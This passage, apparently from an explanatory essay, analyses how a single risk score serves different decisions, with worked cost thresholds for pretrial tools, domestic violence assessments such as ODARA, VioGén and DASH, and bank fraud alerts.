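An omnipredictor's numbers also don't have to be right, even on average. Casacuberta and colleagues constructed omnipredictors whose average prediction is off by at least 0.25, for comparison classes too weak to capture some pattern in the data. They started with an omnipredictor whose predictions are far from the true probabilities. Moving any prediction toward the true probability can't make decisions worse, so they moved only the predictions that were off in one direction. The result still beats every rule in the class, but its errors no longer cancel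 out. A shelter director who added up such scores to estimate how many beds she would need could be badly wrong, although decisions based on thresholds would still meet the guarantee. This extreme case is artificial, but it is a good reason to check calibration separately whenever anyone plans to read the scores as probabilities.

All of these results also assume that future cases resemble past ones, and that the recorded label is the outcome people care about. The most restrictive assumption may be that every action depends on the same outcome.

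### Two defendants with a 32% risk

Many pretrial tools predict "failure", which can mean either missing a court date or committing a new crime. Take two groups of 100 defendants. In the first, 30 people will miss court and 2 will be violent. In the second, 2 will miss court and 30 will be violent. If nobody does both, everyone has a 32% risk of failure, and a perfectly calibrated score gives all 200 the same number.

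The court can take two actions. It can send a reminder before the hearing, with an error cost of 1 for each needless reminder and 19 for each person who gets no reminder and misses court. It can also fit a GPS tag, with the same costs as before, 1 for a needless tag and 4 for violence by someone without a tag. The two actions use different cost units, so costs can be compared only within each action.

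| Who gets the action | Cost, reminders | Cost, tags |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 608 | 128 |
| All 200 | 168 | 168 |
| Only the group likely to miss court | 108 | 218 |
| Only the group likely to be violent | 668 | 78 |

With a combined score, only the first two rows are possible, because every threshold includes either all 200 people or none of them. The court's best option is then to remind everyone and tag no one, which leaves 30 violent people in the second group without a tag. Following the usual formula and tagging everyone above 0.2 would be worse. Better calibration or more cases would not help, because the 32% is already exactly right for both groups and the court would still be unable to tell the two risks apart.

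A combined score would do no harm if the risks rose and fell together. If everyone who scored 0.32 had a 16% risk of violence, the court could convert the score into a risk of violence and set its threshold for tags accordingly. So a score is good enough for an action if, among people with the same score, no other known fact would move the probability of the outcome relevant to that action across the action's threshold. Anyone with records of each outcome can look for such facts.

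Splitting a score need not require more information. The Public Safety Assessment, which New Jersey uses, weights nine facts about a defendant differently for each outcome, as the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) explains. Connecticut faced the same choice. The Urban Institute's *Pretrial Risk Assessment in Connecticut* (2019) reviewed the state's pretrial point scale at the request of its sentencing commission, which asked, among other things, whether separate tools for missed court dates and rearrest would be preferable to a single tool.

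Even two scores may be too few. *Defining Flight Risk* argues that "failure to appear" covers three kinds of behavior that do different amounts of harm. A text reminder can help someone who would otherwise forget a court date, but it won't bring back someone who has left the country. Predicting more outcomes leaves fewer cases of each to learn from, though, and decisions that depend on several outcomes jointly can be very hard to learn. The method in Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, needs data that grows exponentially with the number of outcome dimensions in general, but much more slowly for some loss functions. If each action depends on only one outcome, as with the reminders and tags, using a separate predictor for each outcome avoids this exponential growth.

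Merging outcomes can also mislead people who evaluate a score. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions and warned of omitted-payoff bias. A judge may care about several outcomes, such as missed court dates, violence and whether a defendant loses his job, while the algorithm predicts only one. If researchers measure only that outcome, the algorithm can appear to beat the judge by sacrificing goals they didn't measure. An algorithm trained on missed court dates would detain the first group above and release the second, so it would have an excellent record on missed court dates even though 30 people would be violent.

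Whether reducing one bad outcome makes others worse depends on how the outcomes are related. Kleinberg and colleagues checked other kinds of crime, and in their simulations the algorithm's choices reduced all of them, including violent crime. That answers the concern for the outcomes they could measure, but not for a lost job or a child left without a parent if the court files don't record them.

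### High risk and large benefit

The argument for using p* treats the outcome like rain, which will come or not whatever anyone does. But an advocate calls a woman in order to prevent an assault, so what matters is how far the call lowers her risk. Let r0 be the risk if nobody acts, r1 the risk if somebody does, H the harm from the outcome and K the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when

(r0 − r1) × H > K.

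A risk score estimates only r0. That is enough if the action removes the same fraction e of everybody's risk, because the benefit is then e × r0 × H, and a threshold of K/(e × H) on the risk score selects the right people. Detention comes close to this, since a man in jail can't attack his partner at home. Advocacy may reduce some people's risk by a larger fraction than others'. Suppose a call would lower one woman's risk from 40% to 38%, and another's from 15% to 5% because she has a sister she could stay with. The second call would prevent five times as many assaults, but any threshold that includes the second woman also includes the first. If a shelter's effects differed in the same way, the earlier rule of filling limited places from the highest score down would give the last place to the first woman, even though the second would benefit more.

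Experiments have given mixed results on how often risk and benefit diverge. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a model that predicted how long people would claim unemployment benefits, so that an agency could offer its services to those likely to claim longest. The model predicted better than earlier ones in other states, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much people gained from the services. By contrast, *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that high-risk people seemed to benefit more on average in most of the areas it examined, though people with similar risks differed widely in how much they gained.

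Selecting people by risk can still be reasonable. Nobody can observe the same woman both with and without a call, so estimating r0 − r1 usually takes an experiment, and selecting by a poor estimate of benefit may work worse than selecting by a good estimate of risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that people often find it intuitive that those in most danger deserve help first. A county might accept some loss of efficiency for that reason. But a score that is nearly ideal for detention may be only a rough guide for support, even when both aim to prevent the same assault.

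### A fact that counts in opposite directions

Some decisions depend on more than a probability. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) examines one of them, criminal sentencing. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a risk score. Courts also regard young people as less culpable, which is why the US Supreme Court has banned the death penalty for crimes committed by juveniles. A judge who wants a sentence to reflect both danger and blame should therefore count youth against the defendant when assessing danger and in the defendant's favor when assessing blame.

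Stevenson and Slobogin studied the violence score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret. Its developer designed COMPAS to help prison systems place and treat offenders, and courts later adopted it for pretrial custody, sentencing and parole. Stevenson and Slobogin used 4,020 pretrial cases from Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 to measure how much of the variation in the scores each known fact could explain. Age alone explained 57%. All the measures of criminal history together, including the current charge, explained about 20%, and gender and race together explained about 10%. Age explained only 27% of the variation in the COMPAS score for reoffending of any kind.

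Part of the 57% may come from things that go along with age, such as unemployment, which the data did not include. The paper argues that this makes little practical difference, because young defendants get higher scores either way. Its finding that 18-year-olds score twice as high on average as 40-year-olds is less solid. The original scores were negative, and five points were added to make them positive, so the ratio means little. If the two averages were 3 and 1.5, adding six points instead of five would make them 4 and 2.5, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.6. The share of variation that age explains doesn't depend on how many points are added.

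A 19-year-old with one arrest and a 40-year-old with a long record can get the same score. Treating them alike may be right for pretrial detention, which depends on what a person might do next, but it is wrong for a sentence that depends partly on blame. Changing the threshold can't separate the two men, because their scores are the same. The judge can see a defendant's age, but unless she knows how much of the score comes from age, she can't tell how much to correct. A label like "high risk" also suggests bad character, so youth may end up increasing the blame it ought to reduce. Stevenson and Slobogin want tools to disclose which facts most influenced a score. That would help a judge who had time to use the information, though she would still have to assess culpability separately.

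The conflict disappears if a criminal sentence has only one purpose. In a system that sentenced purely to keep dangerous people off the streets, youth would count only as a risk factor, and the score would fit the decision. Most American systems mix several purposes, and the courts are correspondingly inconsistent in how they treat age. A review of about 60 studies, cited by Stevenson and Slobogin, found that older offenders received longer sentences in 40% of the studies and shorter ones in 57%.

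### A label that stands in for something else

A model learns from recorded data, which may be a poor substitute for the outcome its designers care about. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) says that algorithms often predict something other than what their designers want them to predict. For example, a recommender system predicts what people will click on, although its purpose is to find what they would like.

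The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them, and the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

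Lowering the threshold would have brought in more Black patients, but each reduction would also have brought in healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black ones. A separate threshold for each race could have corrected each group's share of the patients selected, but it would still have picked the patients with the highest predicted costs in each group. The remedy was to change what the algorithm predicted, and Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that their evidence comes from one algorithm at one academic medical center, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But the algorithm was typical of the industry, and any hospital that uses predicted cost to identify sick patients runs the same risk.

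The original score would have suited a finance department forecasting next year's spending, because the department needed to know cost. A label can suit one user of a shared score and fail another, and the user it suits may never notice a problem. Police records of new assaults could have the same defect. If a woman is too frightened to call the police again, the records show no new assault, so a model trained on them would rate cases like hers as safe, and an advocate who relied on its score would be less likely to phone her.

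## How are domestic violence risk scores used for both bail and victim services?

The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA) depends on police records of this kind. The Ontario Provincial Police and researchers at Waypoint Centre, a mental health hospital, created it to estimate the chance that a man who has assaulted his partner will do so again. New Jersey and Maine use it to help decide who is jailed before trial, and New Jersey's legislature has tried to make the same score trigger help for victims.

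### Thirteen items, four of them about the victim

*A brief actuarial assessment for the prediction of wife assault recidivism* (2004) reports that the developers identified 589 offenders from police records and followed them for almost five years on average. They then used regression, which measures how much each fact adds to a prediction, to narrow a large pool of possible predictors to 13. According to *The Validity of Risk Assessments for Intimate Partner violence* (2007), they chose from items police could assess reliably, looked for those that improved predictions of later police contact for spousal assault, and tested the result on new cases. Each item is worth one point. The list below follows the State of New Jersey's *ODARA Scoring Form*.

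| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| The latest assault | He kept her from leaving; he threatened to harm or kill someone |
| His history | Police-recorded assault on a partner or her child; police-recorded assault on anyone else; any violence outside the family; a sentence of 30 days or more; a violation of bail, probation or a restraining order; at least two signs of substance abuse; an assault on her while she was pregnant |
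| Her situation | She fears another assault; the couple have more than one child between them; she has a child with another man; she faces a barrier to support, such as having no phone, no transport or children to care for |

Suppose a woman has two young children at home, one of them from an earlier relationship, and tells the officer she is afraid her partner will hit her again. Those facts alone give him 4 points, even if he has no record. In New Jersey, police are presumed to seek an arrest warrant at 3 points or more. If he was also drunk during the assault and had been drinking heavily that week, he has 5 points, and the prosecutor is presumed to seek his detention.

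A victim's fear and lack of transport are direct reasons for an advocate to offer her help. At a bail hearing, the accused could object that the state wants to jail him partly because of the size of her family. A prosecutor could answer that detention depends on danger and that these items are on the form because they predict new assaults, but their accuracy wouldn't settle whether a court may fairly hold them against him. A state could use all 13 items for referrals and leave these four out of the detention score, if it accepted a probable loss of accuracy.

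Missing answers also matter more for detention, because a man could go to jail over an estimated point. In victim services, an advocate might call a woman because of one, which does little harm. The officer marks an item as unknown if records suggest that it may apply but are unclear. The form allows up to five unknown items, and a table converts the points on the others into an estimated total. With six or more unknowns, the score can't be interpreted. By simple proportion, a man with 2 points on eight known items would have about 3 on thirteen, which would be enough for the warrant presumption.

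### How accurate is it?

ODARA had an AUC of 0.77 in its original sample. Press reports in Maine described this as "77 percent accurate", but AUC measures only how well a score ranks people by risk, so a judge can't learn from it how often people with high scores reoffend.

Results elsewhere have been weaker. *Predictive Properties of the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA)* (2022) tested the tool on 300 men in northern Saskatchewan, 93% of them Indigenous, and found AUCs from 0.58 to 0.67 for partner violence and other reoffending. Another validation, listed by ScienceGate, found an AUC of 0.68 for new physical assaults on a partner, but police could properly apply the tool to only 23% of the family violence cases reported to them.

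That low share follows from ODARA's definition of an assault, which requires physical contact or a death threat made with a weapon in hand, so stalking and unarmed threats don't qualify. The Maine Coalition to End Domestic Violence's *ODARA Summary Scoresheet* also limits the tool to heterosexual partners, and New Jersey told police to base decisions on the score only when a man had assaulted a female partner. These limits are sensible for a prediction but would be hard to defend as limits on who gets help, because a woman whose former husband stalks her may need an advocate as much as anyone with a score.

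Maine began requiring ODARA in January 2015 and New Jersey in 2017. The first published US validation, Radatz and Hilton's *The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment*, came out in 2021 and covered 356 men in New York. Arizona State University researchers have since tested the tool in Maine. The Maine Coalition to End Domestic Violence's *2024 Impact Report* (2024) describes it as valid there and particularly good at predicting new domestic violence felonies.

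A tool can rank men well in a new place and still give the wrong probabilities. *The incidence of police contact for intimate partner violence* (Hanson, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends interpreting the rates attached to ODARA scores in light of base rates. Suppose that 30% of the men in the original population reoffended, but only 15% do in another state. If a score of 5 is equally strong evidence in both places, the 53% risk that New Jersey attaches to it would fall to about 32% in the other state. That is slightly below the 34% that New Jersey attaches to a score of 3, so a prosecutor in the other state who copied New Jersey's detention threshold would seek to jail men whose risk would be too low even for a warrant in New Jersey.

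### One score in New Jersey

Under the 2017 directive, the officer had to tell the victim how police would use her answers and who would see the result. She could decline if she thought taking part would endanger her, in which case the officer had to fill in the form from police files and people who knew the couple. If she took part, the interview and a check of the man's record took about ten minutes, and the form went to the county prosecutor.

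Porrino's directive barred police and prosecutors from giving the score to judges, because the courts believed they needed the legislature's permission to use it. Prosecutors could still describe the facts behind the score, such as an earlier assault or a broken restraining order, so the judge had to weigh the evidence without a number that might have seemed decisive. The directive also restricted the score to law enforcement agencies and gave advocates no access to it.

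Bill S-2051 would have extended the score to both bail and victim services. According to Insider NJ's *Gopal, Singleton Bill to Strengthen Protections for Domestic Violence Victims Passes*, the bill passed the state Senate 39–0 and would have required judges to consider the score when deciding on release. If the score showed an elevated risk, the officer would have had to tell the victim and, if she agreed, connect her with a crisis team or other services. The officer would also have had to charge the accused by complaint-warrant, which puts him in jail for up to 48 hours.

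This was a shared threshold, and the two actions have different errors.

| Decision | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Jail before trial | The accused loses his liberty and perhaps his job; his family loses his income and care | The victim and her children face a new assault |
| Offer of services | Advocates lose time that other women needed; the victim gets an unneeded call | The victim faces a new assault without help |

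Under the bill, officers would have had to check whether any victim needed services immediately, whatever her score. But a woman at elevated risk who wanted a shelter bed and did not want her partner arrested could not have used the score to get only the bed. She could have refused the assessment, which required her consent, and relied on the officer's judgment of what she needed.

The bill also required a tool that indicated an elevated risk of serious injury or death, but the tool it named, ODARA, predicts any new assault on a partner. A man who is likely to shove his wife again can therefore score higher than a man who is less likely to attack his wife again but more likely to kill her if he does.

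New Jersey Governor Philip Murphy vetoed the bill on January 12, 2026. In his veto message, *Senate Bill No. 2051* (2026), he praised standardized risk assessment but wanted legislation to give police, prosecutors, service providers and courts clear guidance on its proper role in each setting. The state's coalition against domestic violence had supported a similar Assembly bill. It asked for amendments so that victims would learn the assessment's purpose and who would see their answers, according to NJSBA's *Capitol Report* (2025).

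### A different division in Maine

Maine law brings domestic violence risk assessments into bail decisions, a step New Jersey's courts refused to take without a statute. The Maine Legislature's *Law enforcement agency responsibilities* requires officers to make a good-faith effort to complete an approved assessment and to send the result to the district attorney and, where appropriate, the bail commissioner, an official who can set bail before a judge sees the case. Under the *Maine Revised Statutes*, a commissioner must try to obtain the result before setting bail in a domestic violence case. *LD1703* (2021) lists the result as evidence that a defendant may be dangerous.

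No score automatically leads to jail. Anne Jordan, a state court official, told the Sun Journal that ODARA "doesn't control whether or not bail gets set" and is one of many facts for the commissioner or judge to consider. Prosecutors can still adopt their own threshold. In 2015 Maeghan Maloney, the district attorney for Kennebec and Somerset counties, said her concern for a victim rose at a score of 7, and that she asked courts for electronic monitoring or bail high enough to hold the defendant to keep victims safe. She also considered strangulation, which ODARA leaves out. In New Jersey, prosecutors were presumed to seek detention at a score of 5.

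Maine mostly offers victim services without requiring a risk score. Police send reports of domestic violence arrests to the nearest regional resource center, and an advocate phones the victim. Courts pass on the contact details of people with temporary protection orders, and child protection workers also refer people. In 2023, advocates reached 3,758 people by contacting them first, 30% of all the survivors they worked with, according to the Maine Coalition to End Domestic Violence.

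The arithmetic supports this arrangement. Even among men who score 0 on ODARA, 7% assault a partner again within about five years, according to figures Wiseman gave New Mexico legislators. If missing a victim is 19 times as bad as making an unneeded call, advocates should call whenever the risk is above 5%. Even the lowest score exceeds that threshold, so they should call every woman whose partner has a score, and the score can't help them choose whom to call. It becomes useful again when they don't have time to call everyone or must decide who gets a service scarcer than a call.

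A high score also does little for a victim if nobody acts on it. According to The County's *Domestic abuse spurred more than half of Maine homicides in 2025*, the state's domestic abuse homicide panel observed that defendants at high risk of further violence typically go free before trial with no structured supervision. The panel wants every district attorney's office to refer such cases to a high-risk response team, in which police, prosecutors and advocates typically plan together. A mistaken referral mainly wastes the team's time, so the score threshold for referral should be well below the one for jail.

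### A forecast built for arraignments

New Jersey and Maine attached decisions to an existing score, whereas Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016), in *Forecasting Domestic Violence*, started with a decision and built a model to inform it. The decision was whether to release someone at arraignment, a brief hearing before a magistrate soon after arrest. Using data from more than 28,000 domestic violence arraignments, they forecast which of three results would occur within two years: an arrest for domestic violence with a physical injury, an arrest for domestic violence without one, or no domestic violence arrest.

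The 2016 summary *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence* describes a model that uses random forests, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. The model needs only information that the courts already hold electronically, such as age and past charges, so nobody has to interview the victim. The most useful predictor was the number of earlier charges for violent crime. Before training the model, its designers can set how much weight to give each kind of error. According to the summary, many people involved think it far worse to release someone who will commit a brutal assault than to detain someone who won't. The designers therefore required very strong evidence before the model classified anyone as a good risk. The summary does not give the ratio they used to weight the two errors.

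The model's forecasts of no new arrest were right about 90% of the time on cases it hadn't been trained on. About 20% of the people magistrates released were arrested again for domestic violence within two years. If magistrates released only those the model classified as good risks, that share might fall to 10%, and the jurisdiction might avoid well over 1,000 arrests a year. The researchers tested this only on past data. No court used the forecasts in real decisions, as PhillyVoice reported.

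The reduction in arrests comes from jailing more people, and the lower arrest rate among those released doesn't show how many. The cases covered four years, according to PhillyVoice, or about 7,000 a year. For a rough estimate, suppose that magistrates would release all 7,000 under current practice. At a 20% rate, police would arrest 1,400 of them again. To avoid 1,000 of those arrests and have a 10% rate among the people released, magistrates would have to release 4,000 and detain 3,000. Only 1,000 of those detained would have been arrested again, so 2,000 would be jailed needlessly. Avoiding more than 1,000 arrests would take still more detentions for each arrest avoided.

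The benefit would also depend on keeping people in jail for the full two years of the forecast. Berk and colleagues chose that period to cover the time until a case ends, but the magistrate's decision covers only the time until the next hearing. The researchers acknowledge that detention is expensive and can harm defendants and their families, and note that the jurisdiction was considering programs to keep some high-risk defendants out of jail.

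Their cost ratio is open to dispute. If their three outcomes are simplified to the risk of any new arrest, and a missed case is four times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold for detention is a 20% risk, which is also the average risk. Any higher ratio would put the threshold below the average, so a magistrate who knew only the charge would detain the defendant. Someone who takes the presumption of release seriously would reject that rule, however good the model was.

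Missing a victim is worse than calling one unnecessarily, so the ratio used for bail leans in the right direction for victim services, but it should be much higher because a call is such a small burden. About 10% of the people the model classifies as good risks are arrested again, so an advocate should call their partners too if missing a victim is more than nine times as bad as making an unneeded call. An advocate who treated "good risk" as a reason not to call would be applying a standard of safety meant for jail decisions. She could choose her own threshold if she had the underlying probabilities, but the three forecast categories already reflect the magistrate's threshold.

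### Police grades in Spain and England

Since 2007, Spain's Interior Ministry has used a system called VioGén to grade the danger to women who report partner violence. An officer answers a standard questionnaire, and the system calculates a grade that determines the minimum protection police must provide, from occasional contact to constant surveillance. Officers may raise the grade but not lower it. This rule makes sense for protection, where underestimating the danger is the worse error. But judges also receive the grade and can use it when considering restraining orders and other measures. An officer who raises a grade to get a woman more patrols also strengthens the case against the accused.

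The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the automatic grade in 95% of cases. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women, 55 of whom (56%) VioGén had placed at negligible or low risk. About 83% of all active cases had one of those two grades, so the grade did carry some information about who was in most danger. Many of the women killed were still below the threshold for stronger protection because so many women in the system were below it. In January 2025 Spain introduced a revised version without the lowest grade, which had meant that police saw no appreciable risk.

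Since 2009 most police forces in England and Wales have used the Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment (DASH) checklist, which has 27 questions. Officers use the answers and their own judgment to grade a case standard, medium or high, and don't have to add up the answers. The grade has mattered most for victim services. A high grade usually brings a specialist adviser and a meeting of police, social services and other agencies about the victim's safety. If police grade a case too low, the victim may get neither.

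Grogger (2024) compared police predictions with what happened later and found an AUC of 0.515, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Police had failed to predict 89% of the cases in which the victim later suffered serious repeat violence. Help given to high-risk victims could have prevented some assaults and so made the predictions look worse than they were, but it can't easily explain the missed cases, since police hadn't judged those victims to be at high risk. In related work, machine learning predicted better from the criminal histories of victim and perpetrator than from the DASH answers, and using both was barely better than using the histories alone.

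Grogger treats misses as the worse error because each one leaves a victim without an offer of protective services. He weights them more heavily, though he admits that he doesn't know how much worse they are. That reasoning supports a low threshold for offering services, but it gives a court no reason to use the same threshold for bail. An AUC close to 0.5 would be a reason for the court to ignore the grade altogether.

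Police have begun to replace the DASH checklist. In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, recommended a new form for officers at the scene, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment. It puts more weight on coercive control, a pattern of threats, isolation and monitoring that a list of physical assaults can miss. In 2025 Jess Phillips, the minister responsible for safeguarding, said that DASH did not work. A better form would help, but it would still have to be used to ration scarce advisers, and a single high grade can't show which women would benefit most from an adviser.

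### Tools made for victims

Jacquelyn Campbell, a nurse and researcher, developed the Danger Assessment in the 1980s to help abused women judge whether their partners might kill them. A woman first marks past assaults on a calendar, which can show her that the violence is getting worse. She then answers 20 yes-or-no questions on topics such as guns, strangulation, jealousy and threats of suicide. The assessment estimates her risk of homicide or near-homicide, which is much rarer than the new assaults that ODARA predicts. The result helps her and an advocate plan what to do next.

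The Lethality Assessment Program, which began in Maryland in 2005, adapts this for police. An officer asks the victim 11 questions. If the victim answers yes to any of the first three, or to at least four of the others, the officer phones a domestic violence hotline from the scene and invites the victim to talk. The officer can also call without enough yes answers if something else seems dangerous. This makes the officer's judgment part of the procedure, whereas the patrol officer in Arizona who flagged a frightened woman with a score of zero had to depart from the form's result to help her.

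Messing, Campbell and colleagues tested the screen in Oklahoma. It flagged about 93% of the women who later suffered near-lethal violence, but correctly ruled out only about 21% of those who did not. Out of 1,000 women who would not have suffered such violence, about 790 would get an unneeded phone call. Those extra calls are reasonable if advocates have time to answer them. If courts jailed the accused based on the same result, they would detain about 790 of every 1,000 men who posed no such danger.

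*The Oklahoma Lethality Assessment Study* (2015) also compared women who received the program with women whom police had helped in the same places before it began. It reported that participants took more steps to protect themselves and suffered less frequent and less severe violence. Women were not assigned to the two groups at random, so other differences between the groups or periods may explain part of the result. Koppa, an economist, later used the program's gradual spread across Maryland to estimate its effect on deaths, and found that killings of women by men fell by roughly 40%. That design avoids comparing volunteers with non-volunteers, but homicides are rare, so the estimate is uncertain.

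These studies test the questions and an immediate call together, so they don't show that the questions select the right women. The call might have helped just as much if officers had offered it to everyone. For a cheap service, testing a universal offer may be more useful, because it would show whether officers need a score before connecting someone with an advocate.

### Three results and one recommendation

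New Jersey's Public Safety Assessment scores the risks of missed court dates and new criminal activity separately, each from 1 to 6, and flags the risk of new violence. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) sets out how staff use these results to produce a recommendation for the court, which makes the decision.

Some charges, such as murder, lead directly to a recommendation against release. For other defendants, a 6 on either scale leads to the same recommendation, unless the charge is too minor for detention. A violence flag combined with a violent current charge also leads to that recommendation. For most other defendants, staff use a table with one scale along each side. The table's recommendations range from release with little or no supervision to home detention or electronic monitoring. Some serious or weapons charges then raise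 the recommendation by one level.

By this stage, the same set of actions covers both the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a crime. At monitoring level 3, a defendant has one phone call and one in-person meeting every other week, whichever risk was the main reason the table put him there. Regular contact may help with both, but detention is a severe response to someone who is likely to miss a hearing, and a reminder offers weak protection against likely violence.

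The framework handles court-date reminders better because everyone released gets them automatically, whatever their scores. An unneeded text message does almost no harm, so the courts don't use a threshold for sending one. Judges can also forbid contact with the victim at any level of supervision.

The risks have to be combined at some point, because a person is either in jail or not, and someone has to decide how much each risk should count toward that decision. A published table at least makes the weighting visible, and courts can change it without rebuilding the scores. Keeping the three results separate until then also makes it easier to check each outcome and so avoid the omitted-payoff bias that Kleinberg and colleagues described. But a court that looks only at the final recommendation loses the information in the separate scores about which risk it is trying to prevent.

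### The case for a common tool

Maine Public's *Maine Adopts New Tool in Domestic Violence Battle* (2015) reported that when the state adopted ODARA, advocates argued it would give everyone a common language and help direct limited resources. The argument has merit, because police meet the victim first, and one short interview spares her from answering the same questions for several officials. A bail commissioner in Waterville said that he often lacked the full facts of an arrest, and that the completed form helped. If police call a case dangerous using a scale the prosecutor doesn't know, the two lose time discussing it when the victim may be in the most danger.

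But most of these benefits come from sharing facts, which agencies can do without sharing a threshold or even a score. New Jersey's prosecutors could tell a judge what a man had done without revealing his ODARA total. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts to produce three results. A police officer could likewise ask one set of questions, then send every case to advocates, cases with signs of lethal danger to the response team, and an estimate of pretrial risk to the court.

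Separate results also have drawbacks. Police need more training, and a woman might hear from an advocate that she is in extreme danger a day after a court has rated her partner a moderate risk. Both assessments could be correct, since one concerns the chance of being killed and the other the chance of any new assault, but someone would have to explain that to her. As a compromise, Maine's domestic abuse homicide panel recommends identifying high-risk offenders by ODARA together with known signs of lethal danger, including strangulation, stalking and suicidal behavior. The Maine Coalition to End Domestic Violence is using the results of the state's ODARA validation study to help carry this out.

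Sharing the victim's answers creates another problem that separate thresholds can't solve. Under New Jersey's directive, completed ODARA forms are open to discovery, the process by which the defense obtains evidence before trial. The defense lawyer can therefore read whether the victim said she was afraid of the accused, and a victim who knows this may hold back. An advocate who asks the same question to plan for her safety doesn't need to record the answer on a form the defense can obtain.

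## What happens when a fraud alert also decides access to an account?

In a domestic violence case, the police, the court and the advocate can each decide what to do about a score. After a fraud alert, the bank makes most of the decisions itself, so one alert can easily set off several. Suppose a customer tries to send $1,000 to someone she has never paid, and the bank's software scores the payment high enough to raise an alert. The bank can ask her to prove who she is, decline the payment, freeze her balance, close her account or report her to the authorities.

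### Five responses to one alert

| Response | Harm if the payment was honest | Harm if it was fraud and the bank held back | Can the bank undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra identity check | The customer loses a minute or gives up on the payment | A thief faces one barrier fewer | Yes, at once |
| Declined payment | The customer pays late; the bank loses a fee | The bank or the customer loses $1,000 | Mostly, since she can try again |
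| Frozen balance | The customer can't pay her rent or buy food | A thief empties the account, and the bank or the customer bears the loss | It can lift the freeze but can't undo a missed rent payment |
| Closed account | The customer has to move her wages and bills to another bank, if one will take her; the bank loses her business | The bank keeps serving a fraudster, and later victims lose money | Rarely in full |
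| Report to the authorities | Investigators lose time, and the customer may face an inquiry | Police may never hear of the crime | No, once investigators have read it |

Customers bear most of the harm from false positives, and closing an account harms them far more than an identity check does. The bank will hear about a mistaken freeze when the customer phones to complain, but it may never learn whether a payment it declined was legitimate. Someone with a grudge could also set off alerts on purpose to lock a customer out of their account.

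### Two thresholds for a $1,000 payment

By Elkan's figures for card payments, declining an honest $1,000 payment costs the bank $40, and approving a fraudulent one costs it $1,020. Declining therefore has the lower expected cost when the probability of fraud is above about 4%.

Closing the account has different costs. Suppose a wrongful closure costs the customer $5,700 and the bank $300 in future profit, for a total of $6,000. Leaving a fraudster's account open costs $1,500 in later fraud, a fairly small sum because the bank will screen those later payments too. The threshold for closure is then a fraud probability of 6,000/7,500, or 80%.

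If the payment has a 20% chance of being fraudulent, the bank should decline it but leave the account open. Declining the payment has an expected cost of $32, compared with $204 for approving it. Closing the account has an expected cost of $4,800, compared with $300 for leaving it open.

If one flag both declined a payment and closed the account, the best shared threshold would be 6,040/8,560, or 71%. The bank would then approve a payment with a 60% chance of being fraudulent, at an expected cost of $612, when declining it would have cost $16. The bank would stop less fraud because each decline would also close an account.

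A bank that counted only its own losses would set a very different threshold for closure. A wrongful closure costs it $300, so it would close accounts at 300/1,800, or 17%. If 100 customers scored 20%, it would close all their accounts, 80 of them wrongly. This would prevent $30,000 of fraud and leave the bank $6,000 better off, but the 80 customers would lose $456,000 in total.

An identity check can help because it produces new evidence. Suppose that 95% of real customers pass it and 10% of thieves do. If the sender of a payment with a 20% chance of fraud passes, the chance falls to 2.6% and the bank should let the payment through. If the sender fails, it rises to 82%, which is enough to decline the payment and, on the figures above, to close the account. Closing it could still be a mistake, because the score predicts only whether the payment is fraudulent, and if a thief has stolen the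 customer's password, she is the victim. Before closing the account, the bank needs evidence about who committed the fraud, which it can't get by changing the threshold on the payment score.

### Reports made on suspicion

Banks in the United States report suspected crime to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, on a form called a suspicious activity report. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies to transactions that involve or add up to at least $5,000, so a single payment of $1,000 wouldn't require a report, but five related ones could. The bank must report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that someone designed the transaction to evade the reporting laws. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for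 the customer, if it can find no reasonable explanation.

This standard is well below proof, and the law doesn't define it as a probability. The bank usually has 30 days to report after detecting the facts, or up to 60 if it has no suspect. In urgent cases, such as ongoing money laundering, it must also phone the police immediately. The bank can therefore decline a payment in seconds and still have weeks to gather evidence before it reports.

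Banks can break the law by failing to report suspicious activity, and they are protected from liability to the people they report, so a cautious bank will report at a low threshold. That may be reasonable for the report alone, since an investigator can set a weak one aside, but each weak report takes time from stronger ones. In guidance issued with the banking regulators, FinCEN (2025) tried to reduce needless filings. Cash transactions over $10,000 require a separate report, and criminals sometimes stay below that amount to avoid it. FinCEN explained that a transaction near $10,000 isn't enough by itself to require a suspicious activity report, and that banks don't have to document a decision not to file.

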